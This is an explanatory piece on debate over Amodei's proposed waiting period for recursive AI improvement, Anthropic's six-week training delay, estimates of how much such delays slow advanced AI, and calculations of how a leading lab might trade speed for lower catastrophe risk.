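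In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called on 30 November for legislation that would include a 60-to-90-day wait before companies could use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei considered the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

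The effect on dangerous capabilities is probably much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week postponement delays their arrival by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic moved one training run and continued its other research, so it can use better methods when the run begins. A waiting period has more effect because it applies to one model after another:

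| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from a very uncertain model. The longer period assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous.

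A delay of two or three days also does little harm. In the cancer example, about 5,500 to 8,000 more people would die if the new treatments were delayed by the same amount. The safety benefit may be larger than the short delay suggests, since Anthropic still has at least six weeks to work on security before the training run begins. But outsiders can't easily check how it uses that time. Tech Trenches notes that only Anthropic knew the original date, and that Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus before the essay presented it as a safety measure.

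A longer pause by one company could give a rival the lead. If a company three months ahead pauses for six months, it delays the frontier by only three months, and its rival leads for the next three. This could make things worse if the rival is less careful. The pause could still be worthwhile if the first company uses it to find safety methods that both can use, or if its example persuades others to join.

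Amodei's reasons for rejecting a pause include AI's benefits, his belief that AI can be built safely, and the risk that authoritarian states will build it first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. Amodei's answer would show how much of the disagreement is about China and how much is about whether the technology is safe.

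The AI Futures Project wants a far longer slowdown. Its July proposal would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland argues that making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than America's lead over China, so it requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to allow time for negotiations. If they failed, he would resume research as slowly as competition allowed. Semafor's *View* doubts that political leaders will cooperate that much, but suggests that existing AI could support years of innovation and growth even if it stopped improving. If so, a pause would do less harm than the case for speed implies, though it would still hurt patients waiting for discoveries that only better AI could make.

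Gan calculates whether a leading company could slow down enough to be safe without losing its lead. The calculation uses the AI Futures Project's judgements, including a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if the company goes at full speed and takes 18 months to get from automated coding to AI that beats top experts. It also assumes a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, which gives the company 30 months in total to make the move.

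To keep the monthly risk near 1 per cent, safety research would have to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous. That would take at least 17 months with all of the company's computing power. The company can do much of this work first, because its computing power quadruples each year. If it delays development by a year, it can do the same research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety.

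In one version of the plan, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of the company's services over five years. This assumes that safety research is about as productive as the project's figures imply. If it is less than 57 per cent as productive as that, no plan can keep the risk that low without giving up the lead. Nobody has yet measured how productive safety research is.
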